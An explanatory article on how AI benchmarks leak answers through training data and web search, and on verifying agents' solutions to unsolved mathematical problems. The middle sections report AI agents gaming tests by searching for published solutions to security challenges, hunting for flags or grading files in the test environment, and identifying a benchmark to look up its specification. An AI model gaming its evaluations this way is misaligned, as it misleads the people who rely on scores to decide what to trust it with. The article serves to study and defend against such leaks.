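# Benchmark contamination and verification in tests of AI agents on tasks without known answers

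## Benchmarks, ground truth and the kinds of task that lack it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI systems, or to successive versions of one system, and compare the scores. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and companies and governments consult them when they decide what to trust a system with. In most benchmarks, as in a school exam, the right answers are already known, and scoring means comparing the system's output with them.

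Scoring AI systems against known answers has two weaknesses. First, a system can encounter a benchmark's tasks or answers in its training data or through a web search during the test, so that its score overstates its ability. Evaluators call this contamination. Second, much of the work people want from AI has no answer key. Nobody has the solution to an open mathematical problem or knows the result of next year's election. A test that uses such tasks needs another way to tell success from failure, and every known method introduces its own errors.

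### The parts of a benchmark

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as code execution or web search. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that books flights. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. For the booking agent, the inputs might be a customer's request and the airline's rules, and the criteria would define a correct booking. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, sets its limits and records its work, so a score describes the model and its harness together. Anthropic divides the harness into one part that lets the model act as an agent and another that runs the test and collects the results.

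Each attempt at a task is a trial. A trial produces a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The two can differ, as when the agent's last message reads "Your flight has been booked" but the airline's database holds no reservation.

The grader turns the agent's output into a score. It can be a program that queries the database, or a person or another language model that reads the transcript. Programs are quick and cheap and give the same score every time, but they often reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can handle free text, though their scores vary between runs and need checking against human scores. Human experts' scores serve as the standard, but experts are slow and expensive.

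The score combines the grader's verdicts over all tasks and trials, and its meaning depends on how they are combined. An agent that books correctly in 75% of trials will get all three of three trials right about 42% of the time (0.75³), and at least one right about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). An airline needs all three to be right, while someone with an open mathematical problem needs only one correct solution in many attempts, provided that they can recognise it.

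Ground truth is the correct outcome of a task, established independently of the system under test. In a flight-booking task, for example, if the request and the airline's rules allow only one flight, the test's designer can work out the correct reservation in advance, and the grader only has to check for it. An answer key is a person's record of the ground truth, and it can be wrong, as audits of benchmarks have found.

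Designers also use known answers to check the test itself. Anthropic advises them to write a reference solution for each task, a working output that passes all the graders, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work. The company says that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. A designer without a solution cannot draw that conclusion. If every agent fails at an open problem, the problem may be too hard or have no solution, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers, and the scores are the same in each case.

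### The test-oracle problem

Software engineers ran into this difficulty decades ago. They test a program by running it on some input and comparing the result with the correct output. This requires a test oracle, a procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect; the term goes back to William Howden's work of 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research on how to obtain one. Computers have become good at generating test inputs, as Barr and colleagues point out, but a new input is of little use to a tester who cannot tell whether the output is right.

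In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, programs that are "non-testable" because people wrote them "in order to determine the answer in the first place" (quoted by Barr and colleagues). One example is a simulation of how a new bridge will sway in a storm, since engineers who knew the right figure would not need to run it. Another is an agent that works on an unsolved problem.

Testers can partly get round the problem by commissioning a pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes independently for the same purpose. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a fault. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both teams may have made the same mistake.

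They can also look for a metamorphic relation, a property that must hold between several runs of the same program. For example, they can test a program that computes e^x without knowing the value of e^0.3, because e^0.3 × e^−0.3 must equal 1. If its outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 do not multiply to 1, apart from rounding, the program is faulty. But a program that returns 1 for every input passes this test, and so does one that computes 2^x by mistake.

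When no such relation is available, a person has to judge the output, and people make mistakes too. In a study by Staats and others, cited by Barr and colleagues, people checked properties that a tool had inferred from a set of Java programs. They misclassified half of the incorrect properties.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Barr and colleagues define an oracle's errors by comparing it with a perfect oracle, G, which they call the ground truth. G always gives the right answer, but nobody can have it outside trivial cases. The actual oracle is D, and D(a) means that it accepts the behaviour a. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). They write that, in general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

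The same definitions fit a benchmark's grader. Passing a wrong answer is a false acceptance, a failure of soundness, and failing a correct answer is a false rejection, a failure of completeness. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* takes the standpoint of a tester looking for faults and calls these errors a "miss" and a "false alarm" respectively. It treats an oracle as a useful tool that sometimes points to the wrong decision. Either error is easy to eliminate alone, because a grader can avoid false acceptances by failing every answer or false rejections by passing every answer.

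A grader that read only the agent's last message would falsely accept its claim to have made a booking that never happened. False rejections occur even when the answer is known. Anthropic reports that a grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". In the company's other example, a flight-booking test, one of its models found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen, but the grader failed it. The designers had not settled whether the task was to serve the customer or to apply the policy as the airline meant it, so it is unclear whether this was a false rejection.

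False acceptance does more damage when correct answers are rare, as they are on unsolved problems. Suppose a hypothetical grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. On an easy exam with 800 correct answers out of 1,000, it accepts 720 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so nearly 99% of the accepted answers are correct. On hard open questions with 10 correct answers out of 1,000, it accepts 9 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted answers are correct. In general, if a share p of the answers is correct and the grader has a false-rejection rate r and a false-acceptance rate f, the correct share of accepted answers is p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f].

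Repeated attempts make a grader more likely to accept a wrong answer. If it accepted 5% of wrong answers and its errors were independent, an agent that submitted 50 wrong answers to one problem would have at least one accepted 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A grader that is an ordinary program makes the same mistake every time, so the danger is instead a particular kind of wrong answer that always passes.

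### Four kinds of task without ground truth

Tasks lack ground truth for different reasons, and the reason determines what a grader can still do.

Some problems have no known solution, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Factoring a large number is the standard example. Most people would need a while to split 8,051 into two smaller factors, but only a few seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. When a number has hundreds of digits, finding its factors can become practically impossible, while multiplying them stays easy. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap, and a program that does the checking is a verifier. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, chose a set of mostly unsolved mathematical problems because they have this gap. A verifier can still accept a worthless answer if its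 conditions are incomplete. For example, 1 × 8,051 is also a correct multiplication, so the verifier must require both factors to exceed 1.

Most open problems in mathematics instead ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to multiply out, as both *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, point out. These two benchmarks make such problems checkable by stating each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

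Other tasks, such as planning delivery routes, may have no known best answer, but each attempt can still be measured. A company with several vans, hundreds of addresses and promised delivery times may be unable to prove which plan is the shortest. Yet anyone can add up the kilometres of a given plan, confirm that it reaches every address on time, and see that 412 km beats 430 km. There is no set pass mark, so whether 412 km is good depends on what it is compared with, such as last year's route or a length that no plan can beat. Wang and colleagues also include problems of this type, and count a result as a success only if it improves on the best one in the published literature.

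Other tasks have no result that can be checked by calculation or measurement, so someone has to judge quality. If an agent reads a research paper and writes a follow-up study, for example, many different studies would be good, and no list could contain them all. Anthropic's rule for a well-made task is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. Research tasks make this rule hard to meet because experts may disagree about whether a survey of the evidence is comprehensive. The standard also depends on the purpose, since a market scan and a scientific report need different things. Graders often use a rubric, a list of separate conditions that they mark as met or unmet. This makes their verdicts easier to compare, but the list may not capture what makes a study good.

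Some answers cannot be looked up because they do not exist yet, such as next month's inflation rate. An agent can forecast the rate, and a simple program can compare the forecast with the official figure when the statistical office publishes it some weeks later. Grading requires no expertise as long as the question specifies the date and the index. One forecast shows little because a poor forecaster can be lucky once, so a tester must collect many questions and wait for all the answers.

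The boundaries between these kinds of task depend on who lacks the answer. A person who makes a large number by multiplying two primes knows the factors and can leak them. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Some require a mathematical proof, while others require the title of a novel from a half-remembered plot, which somebody may well know. Because a question in the set may have been solved elsewhere, as the researchers concede, an unanswered question protects less against leaks than an unsolved one.

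### Leakage against ease of marking

Tasks with known answers are easy to mark, but the answers can leak. Much of benchmark design is deciding how much of that risk to accept, because tasks without known answers leave nothing to copy but are hard to mark.

When a benchmark has known answers, designers try to limit leaks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a group of government bodies, recommends keeping questions or answers private. For unsolved problems, Wang and colleagues argue that the solutions are in no training corpus, so a correct one would be a sign of real discovery. This argument is sound as far as copying goes, but it still depends on the grader to establish that a solution is correct. Without answers to compare against, Nie and colleagues had to use language models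 to screen out wrong solutions before human experts looked at the rest. They warn that these screening procedures, which they call validators, are often wrong. To measure how often, they had to use a different set of questions with known answers.

Factoring a number and forecasting next month's inflation seem to avoid the trade-off, because neither answer is available to copy and both are easy to mark. But forecasts can't be marked until the outcome is known, and tasks with checkable solutions are a small part of what people want agents to do. A benchmark made up only of factoring problems would reveal almost nothing about an agent's ability to write a research paper. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to test whatever machines can score instead of the ability the evaluator set out to measure.

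Protection from leaks is also temporary. The solutions to open problems cannot enter training data, Adamczewski writes, "at least until they are solved". After that, the proof may be published and a later model may learn it in training. Adamczewski proposes removing the problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the smaller set that is left.

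## How answers leak into training and test sessions

Answers leak both in training and during tests, and preventing one kind of leak does little to prevent the other. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that an agent with web access can look up solutions even to tasks that appeared after its model's release.

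### From publication to recall

Answers can leak into training data once they are published, and they are often public before the benchmark is. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent must repair the code without seeing the tests used to grade the repair. The reference answer is the repair that the project's programmers wrote, which was on the web before the benchmark was built.

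AI developers collect web text with a crawler, a program that copies pages automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a crawler that gathers public pages, follows the access instructions that site owners post, and skips pages that require a password or a sign-in. Such a crawler can copy a benchmark that is posted openly, and it can also copy a password-protected one if somebody reposts it on a public page.

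In training, the model learns to predict each piece of text from the text before it, and it can memorize some passages almost word for word. If a test later includes a task from one of those passages, the model can reproduce the answer instead of working it out.

A model can score higher by recalling information about a task, even if it does not recall the answer word for word. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Django, a web-programming library, whose tests require a new parameter that is not in the task description. While working on the repair, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and roughly the version of Django that introduced it, which is information from the release notes. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI compares such models to students who have seen an exam in advance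 and do better even if they have not memorised the answers.

### Tests for training contamination

Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with a benchmark. In the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three filters. One removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from a benchmark. Another removed any document if more than 40% of its runs of 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) also appeared in a benchmark. The last looked for canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters that benchmark designers insert to mark text that should not be used for training.

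Searches for overlapping text miss paraphrases, because changing one token in every 20 is enough to leave no run of 20 intact. Anthropic found that rephrased questions from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, had survived all three filters, along with official solutions and answers written by models. A transcript revealed the contamination. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written as a fraction in lowest terms. Claude Opus 4.5 made a small error and arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237 (from 109/128). Anthropic is concerned that contamination also inflated the 99.79% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on the 2025 AIME.

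Outsiders cannot search a company's training data, but they can give the model a task's identifier or a fragment of its text, ask it to complete the rest from memory, and compare the result with the original. A long, exact match is hard to explain unless the model saw the task in training. A short match is weaker evidence, since a good programmer might guess a two-line repair. Failure to recite a task does not rule out exposure, because the model may have learned something useful from a text it cannot quote.

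Evaluators can also compare scores on tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a model solves 70% of the older tasks and 50% of the newer ones, the cause may be contamination, or the newer tasks may be harder. The comparison also fails if evaluators date tasks by the benchmark's release instead of by when the answers first appeared. A benchmark released after the cutoff may consist of bugs that programmers fixed years earlier.

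Researchers can check for contamination without relying on dates by writing new items that imitate an old test and seeing whether scores fall. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites one such rebuilt test, the school-arithmetic set GSM1k, as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families. The new items must be as difficult as the old ones, or a drop in scores means little. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that a model can gain from training on a benchmark's format alone. If so, the model would keep that advantage on the rebuilt test, and the method would miss it. Rebuilding is hardly possible for unsolved problems, because nobody knows how difficult they are.

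### Reproduced fixes in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published the most direct evidence of training contamination in a major agent benchmark. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had helped create in 2024. OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models, then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

A fourth model, GPT-5, questioned the model under test. For every task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the reference fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out task-specific details and could change its approach after each one. A model judge rated how much new information each reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers, its questions could have revealed them, so another judge checked the strong cases for this. OpenAI's staff then read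 the strong examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned the fix and details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 was given a hint about a missing username and produced a fix that also covered a missing password, as the original fix did. The quoted comment is stronger evidence of leakage than the password check, which a careful programmer might have added unprompted.

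OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks. The experiment shows that all three models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI still concluded that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. For this reason, and because an audit had found faulty tests, it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. The same probing found some contamination in that set too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete fix verbatim.

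### Answers found during a web search

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI coined the term "search-time contamination" for leaks in which an agent retrieves clues to an answer from a source derived from the benchmark. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with questions that have short factual answers; and GPQA, with graduate-level science questions. They logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any page's address pointed to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

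The share of contaminated questions was about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, so the headline figure of about 3% is too high for SimpleQA. The count covers only web addresses that contain the benchmark's name, so it misses copies on other sites or under other names. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

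In some transcripts the agent found the published answer, compared it with its own calculation and submitted the published one. Higher accuracy on contaminated questions could have another cause, such as the questions being easier, so Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by approximately 15%. They plot this as a difference in accuracy, which suggests percentage points, but do not state the unit. If it is percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (3.4% of 15), though leading models on such benchmarks are sometimes only a point or two apart.

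Blocking one site also leaves agents free to search the rest of the web. When the team limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, agents scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than they did with unrestricted search. Newer pages had apparently helped them. Some of those pages may have contained the questions, but others may have been ordinary sources. The date filter was also imperfect, so the contamination rate can't be calculated from this experiment.

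Anthropic met the same problem on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. In March 2026 it corrected its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detection procedure flagged answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The procedure flagged 11 answers in the configuration where several copies of the model work together. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its list of blocked sites and reran those 11 questions. The system still answered 8 correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9% and understated what the system could do, since it evidently didn't need the leak for most of these questions.

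Agents can also find such leaks deliberately. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe BrowseComp runs in which agents processed about 30 million tokens, then began to identify the questions as part of a test and searched the web for the benchmark's specification. Longer runs give agents more chances to do this, and the hardest questions require long runs.

### Searches for solutions to security challenges

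Estimates of how often agents find or look for ready-made solutions differ by a factor of 100, even on a single benchmark. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from past hacking competitions, in which competitors break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, the flag. After a competition, participants often post explanations of how they solved the challenges, so many of the solutions are online.

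CAISI built a language-model tool to search the transcripts of its earlier tests for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case it found. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of an online solution three times, OpenAI's older model o3 did so once, and the other models never did. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice found a later version of the code in which someone had already fixed the bug. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file that the agents could read. It concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that attempts were much more common, but warned that the tool may have missed cases.

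The security company Dreadnode reported far higher rates in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. The models could run code and search the web. Each model attempted every challenge three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once with a plain request to solve the challenge legitimately and not look for its solution, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure.

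The team audited all 1,518 runs and excluded 23 from the analysis because one model had mostly stopped without trying. A model judge read each transcript. A program then scanned the transcripts for suspicious searches and commands, because the judge tended to miss signs of cheating in long ones. When the two disagreed, the judge reviewed the transcript again, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements.

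| Instruction | Passes | Passes with signs of cheating | Clean passes as a share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Plain request | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Threat of failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models showed signs of cheating on at least one challenge, nearly always by searching the web. Kouremetis and colleagues report that CAISI had found cheating in about 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and that another audit had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. They attribute the gap partly to their broader definition, which counts any search that named the challenge or the competition, even if it found no solution. CAISI's figure covers only successful use of a solution. No rule forbade searching in the runs without an instruction, so "cheating" there means that the pass is poor evidence of hacking skill, not that the agent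 disobeyed.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently solve many of the challenges whose solutions they had searched for, so the figure of 37.1% does not mean that the models lacked the skill to pass them. Without an instruction, only 2 of GPT-5.4's 10 passes were clean, and the researchers describe its score as inflated fivefold. After the plain request, 9 of its 11 passes were clean. For Claude Opus 4.8, clean passes rose from 8 of 19 to 20 of 20. Both increases exceed the roughly four tasks that the researchers attribute to chance. The clean passes in the first row of the table therefore probably understate the models' ability.

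The challenges date from 2022 to 2024, so a model may have learned the published solutions in training. An audit of the test transcript would not detect this.

The warnings also changed how agents cheated. The number of runs with suspicious web searches fell from 161 without an instruction to 25 with the threat, while the number in which agents searched the test environment for flags or grading files rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Eight models still had at least one pass with signs of cheating under the strictest instruction.

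### Leaks when nobody knows the answer

An unsolved problem has no answer to copy, but test designers may mistakenly believe that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, a mistake of this kind caused a public dispute over the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved.

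Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had identified 10 problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about, and "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, who later explained that the excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about help in searching the existing literature.

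Finding a forgotten proof is useful, and it made Bloom's list more accurate, but it requires a different ability from proving the result. A program that checked the 10 proofs would have correctly accepted them, because it tests whether a proof is valid, not where it came from. Only a search of the literature, preferably by specialists, can establish that a result is new, and even specialists overlook papers. OpenAI seems to have learned this lesson. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* relays a press report that the company published its next major Erdős claim, in May 2026, with supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom.

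Near-solutions are harder to classify. A paper may prove all but one case of a conjecture, or a known theorem may imply the conjecture in a few lines that nobody has written down. In the months after the dispute, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list, mostly by searching the literature, but in many cases language models combined published theorems. Such combinations are new proofs, and human mathematicians often work this way too. How much credit they deserve depends on how much was left to do, which a verifier's pass or fail does not record.

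A model may also recognize data from a published study and recall the findings. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) tests scientific discovery using 40 peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and 2024. For each study, the agent receives the raw data and a neutral research goal, but not the paper, its conclusions or its method. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* calls these tasks "blind" but acknowledges that a model may have read the papers in training. It claims only that its procedure hides the answers, not that the tasks are free of contamination.

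Recalling the source paper would directly earn an agent few points, because matching the paper's findings is worth at most 10 out of 100. Most of the score depends on the evidence the agent assembles for its own claims. The novelty rating is more vulnerable to recall. A claim counts as new if it goes beyond the literature up to a cutoff date, and the developers chose a date before the source study appeared. A model that remembered the study's conclusion could therefore present it as a new finding. The four agents tested earned 83% to 87% of the novelty points. The developers consider this consistent with claims formed from the data, but recall would produce the same result.

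An unsolved problem also loses its protection from leaks once an agent solves it. If the proof is published, any agent with web access can find it the next day, even before it enters training data. If two more agents pass by using that proof, the benchmark records three successes for one discovery. Keeping the proof private would prevent this, but mathematicians could not then check or use it. Published transcripts of failed attempts can also leak promising partial steps.

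Finally, when a benchmark's problems and verifier are public, a developer can train a model on the problems by running the verifier on every attempt and reinforcing those that pass. This works even if nobody knows the answers. If the model finds a valid solution to an open problem this way, the discovery is real, but it happened during training, perhaps after an enormous number of attempts, and the model may only be repeating it in the test. The score is then not comparable with that of a model that sees the problem for the first time, and is weak evidence of how the trained model would do on other problems. Any gap in the verifier's conditions makes this worse, since training would also reinforce invalid solutions that pass.

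*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* releases its tasks and scoring program, and recommends using the automatic score as feedback for agents that repeatedly improve themselves. This could help build better research agents, but an agent improved on the benchmark's 40 tasks would need other tasks for a fair test.

### What the defences cost

Private tasks protect against both routes while they stay private. OpenAI points to GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. It calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". However, outsiders cannot check private tasks for errors or repeat the test. The tasks are also hard to keep secret, because anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's servers has to send them there. Access controls are an easier compromise, but Han and colleagues found that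 users had reposted two benchmarks with such controls, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, without restrictions. Privacy helps little with a famous open problem, because its statement is already public.

Canary strings are easy to add, but they work only if everyone who copies a benchmark keeps them and every developer filters for them. Han and colleagues found reposted copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the string removed. The original sources, such as the bug fixes behind SWE-bench Verified, never had one. Anthropic suggests that benchmark users also attach canaries to models' responses, because such responses were among the texts that escaped its filters.

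Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a second use of canaries, which is to hide random values in parts of the test environment that an honest solver has no reason to open. If one of these values appears in an agent's output, the evaluator should distrust the score. This method detects cheating but doesn't prevent it, and it would miss an agent that found the solution on the web.

Tasks lose their value as they age, so benchmarks need a steady supply of new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare over time, because a higher score this year may only mean that this year's tasks are easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison and adding a changing set of recent ones. Testing agents on live systems would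 provide the freshest tasks, but it could damage those systems, and nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions. Models could write new tasks cheaply, but they may have the same blind spots as the models being tested.

Cutting off the network stops web searches completely, but many tasks need internet access. CAISI had allowed it on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software the tasks required, and BrowseComp requires agents to browse the web. An agent working on an open research question needs to read the literature, as a scientist does. Evaluators can instead block particular sites and review the transcripts. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of pages and used a model to read every transcript, and people checked the ones it flagged. An improved procedure later found three cases that this had missed, and the score dropped from 53.1% to 53.0%.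 Evaluators can also easily instruct agents not to cheat. In Dreadnode's test, this instruction did not reduce the share of clean passes, but some models still cheated.

Retiring solved items, as Adamczewski proposes, makes a benchmark smaller and removes its record of success. For example, if a model solves six of 100 open problems and those six are retired, it scores zero on the remaining 94. If a newer model also scores zero on those 94, evaluators cannot tell whether it is better than the older model, worse or equally good.

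## Checking solutions to unsolved problems by program

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Until August 2026, nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, too many to try one by one, but a program can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. A programmer can write this check from the definition alone, without knowing a solution or whether one exists.

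### From proposal to retirement

The Hadamard matrix is one of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced a pilot version with 14 problems in January 2026 and reported that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve each one. The number who had seriously tried ranged from 2–4 for some problems to 50–100 for others. In July 2026 Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems.

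Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board reviews them. Each problem comes with an explanation of why it matters, a precise prompt for AI systems and a verifier written for that problem alone. The prompts are public, but Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers.

Will Brian contributed a problem about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, and groups of those points, called edges. The problem asks for a hypergraph with as many vertices as possible, each belonging to at least one edge. For any selection of edges, the number of vertices that lie in exactly one selected edge must not exceed a given number n. For n = 2, the edges {1,2} and {1,3} satisfy this limit with three vertices. Selecting either edge alone gives a count of two, and so does selecting both, because vertex 1 then lies in two selected edges.

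Mathematicians already had a construction that works for every n and reaches 43 vertices for n = 15, but they believed a better one existed. The prompt requires an improvement by a constant factor that takes effect by n = 15. The agent must submit a Python function that takes n and outputs the hypergraph, and the function must finish within 10 minutes on a typical laptop for n up to 100.

When a problem asks for an algorithm that produces a construction for every n, no program can test every case. Epoch AI's verifiers instead run the submitted algorithm on a challenge set of values of n that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them very probably works in general, but the test does not prove it.

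Epoch AI has no correct solution to try a verifier on, so it tests the verifier on variants of the problem whose solutions are known. During the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think generally solved these variants but showed little promise on the open problems. People and AI models also review the verifiers' code, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Tests on variants can still miss a fault that appears only with solutions to the open version.

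Brian's problem was the first that an AI system solved. In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. The problem comes from a conjecture that Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had since tried several times to prove without success, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. In comments quoted in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian said he had wondered whether the same approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

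Epoch AI then ran other models on the problem four times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never did. The solution existed by then, so the successes show mathematical ability only if the models did not find it online. Epoch AI did not check whether these models could prove that their constructions work for every n. A later project, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, developed the result in about 6,300 lines of formal proof.

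When a verifier accepts a solution, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page, but adds the solution to the headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Epoch AI then retires the problem, since a later system could look up the answer. If the task was to beat a record, the first improvement counts as the solution, because few people will have tried to beat the new record. Because it retires solved problems, Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for individual systems.

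The number of problems counted as solved by AI depends on how much human help is allowed. In August 2026 a team that used AI found a polynomial whose roots have a rare pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. Epoch AI credited humans because one team member had said the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. In September it added a "human + AI" label for results in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting results with this label as AI solutions in a simple comparison of human and AI totals.

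Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark in July 2026 after deciding that it had never been notable enough to include, regardless of the solution's merits.

### What a program cannot check

The program that checks a Hadamard matrix cannot check an argument that none exists. If no such matrix had existed, an agent that found this out could not have passed. Many problems are one-sided in this way. Epoch AI leaves out those where mathematicians agree that the object does not exist, such as a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It keeps problems on which opinion is divided, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture, a central question about four-dimensional shapes. If somebody proves in an ordinary paper that the object does not exist, and mathematicians accept the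 proof, Epoch AI updates the benchmark by hand.

An object may also exist but be too large for the verifier to check. Epoch AI withdrew an algebra problem about stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients because it lost confidence that any counterexample would be small enough to check.

Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence in place of proof. For instance, mathematicians believe that nobody can factor certain very large integers within a set time without a general breakthrough. A program that factors them probably relies on such a breakthrough, but its successes don't prove that it can factor other integers. Epoch AI listed in advance other reasons a pass might mean less than it seems. An AI company could use a month of supercomputer time on a search that needs little insight, or a forgotten paper might already contain most of the solution. A verifier might also accept an object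 that lacks the conceptual advance the verifier's designer had in mind.

Verifiers can also miss correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers were not reliable enough in this respect. One asked for an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing is enough to untie a given knot, and Epoch AI had presented it in January as an example of a possible breakthrough. The other asked for a surface with many singularities, and its verifier could not handle one of the methods described for solving it.

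Because each solution must be an object or algorithm that a program can test, the set leans towards constructions, mainly in combinatorics and number theory. This requirement largely excludes work such as developing a new theory. Epoch AI warns that AI may be unusually good at problems that programs can check, in which case progress on the benchmark would be weak evidence of AI's ability in other mathematics.

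### Percentages when some problems have no solution

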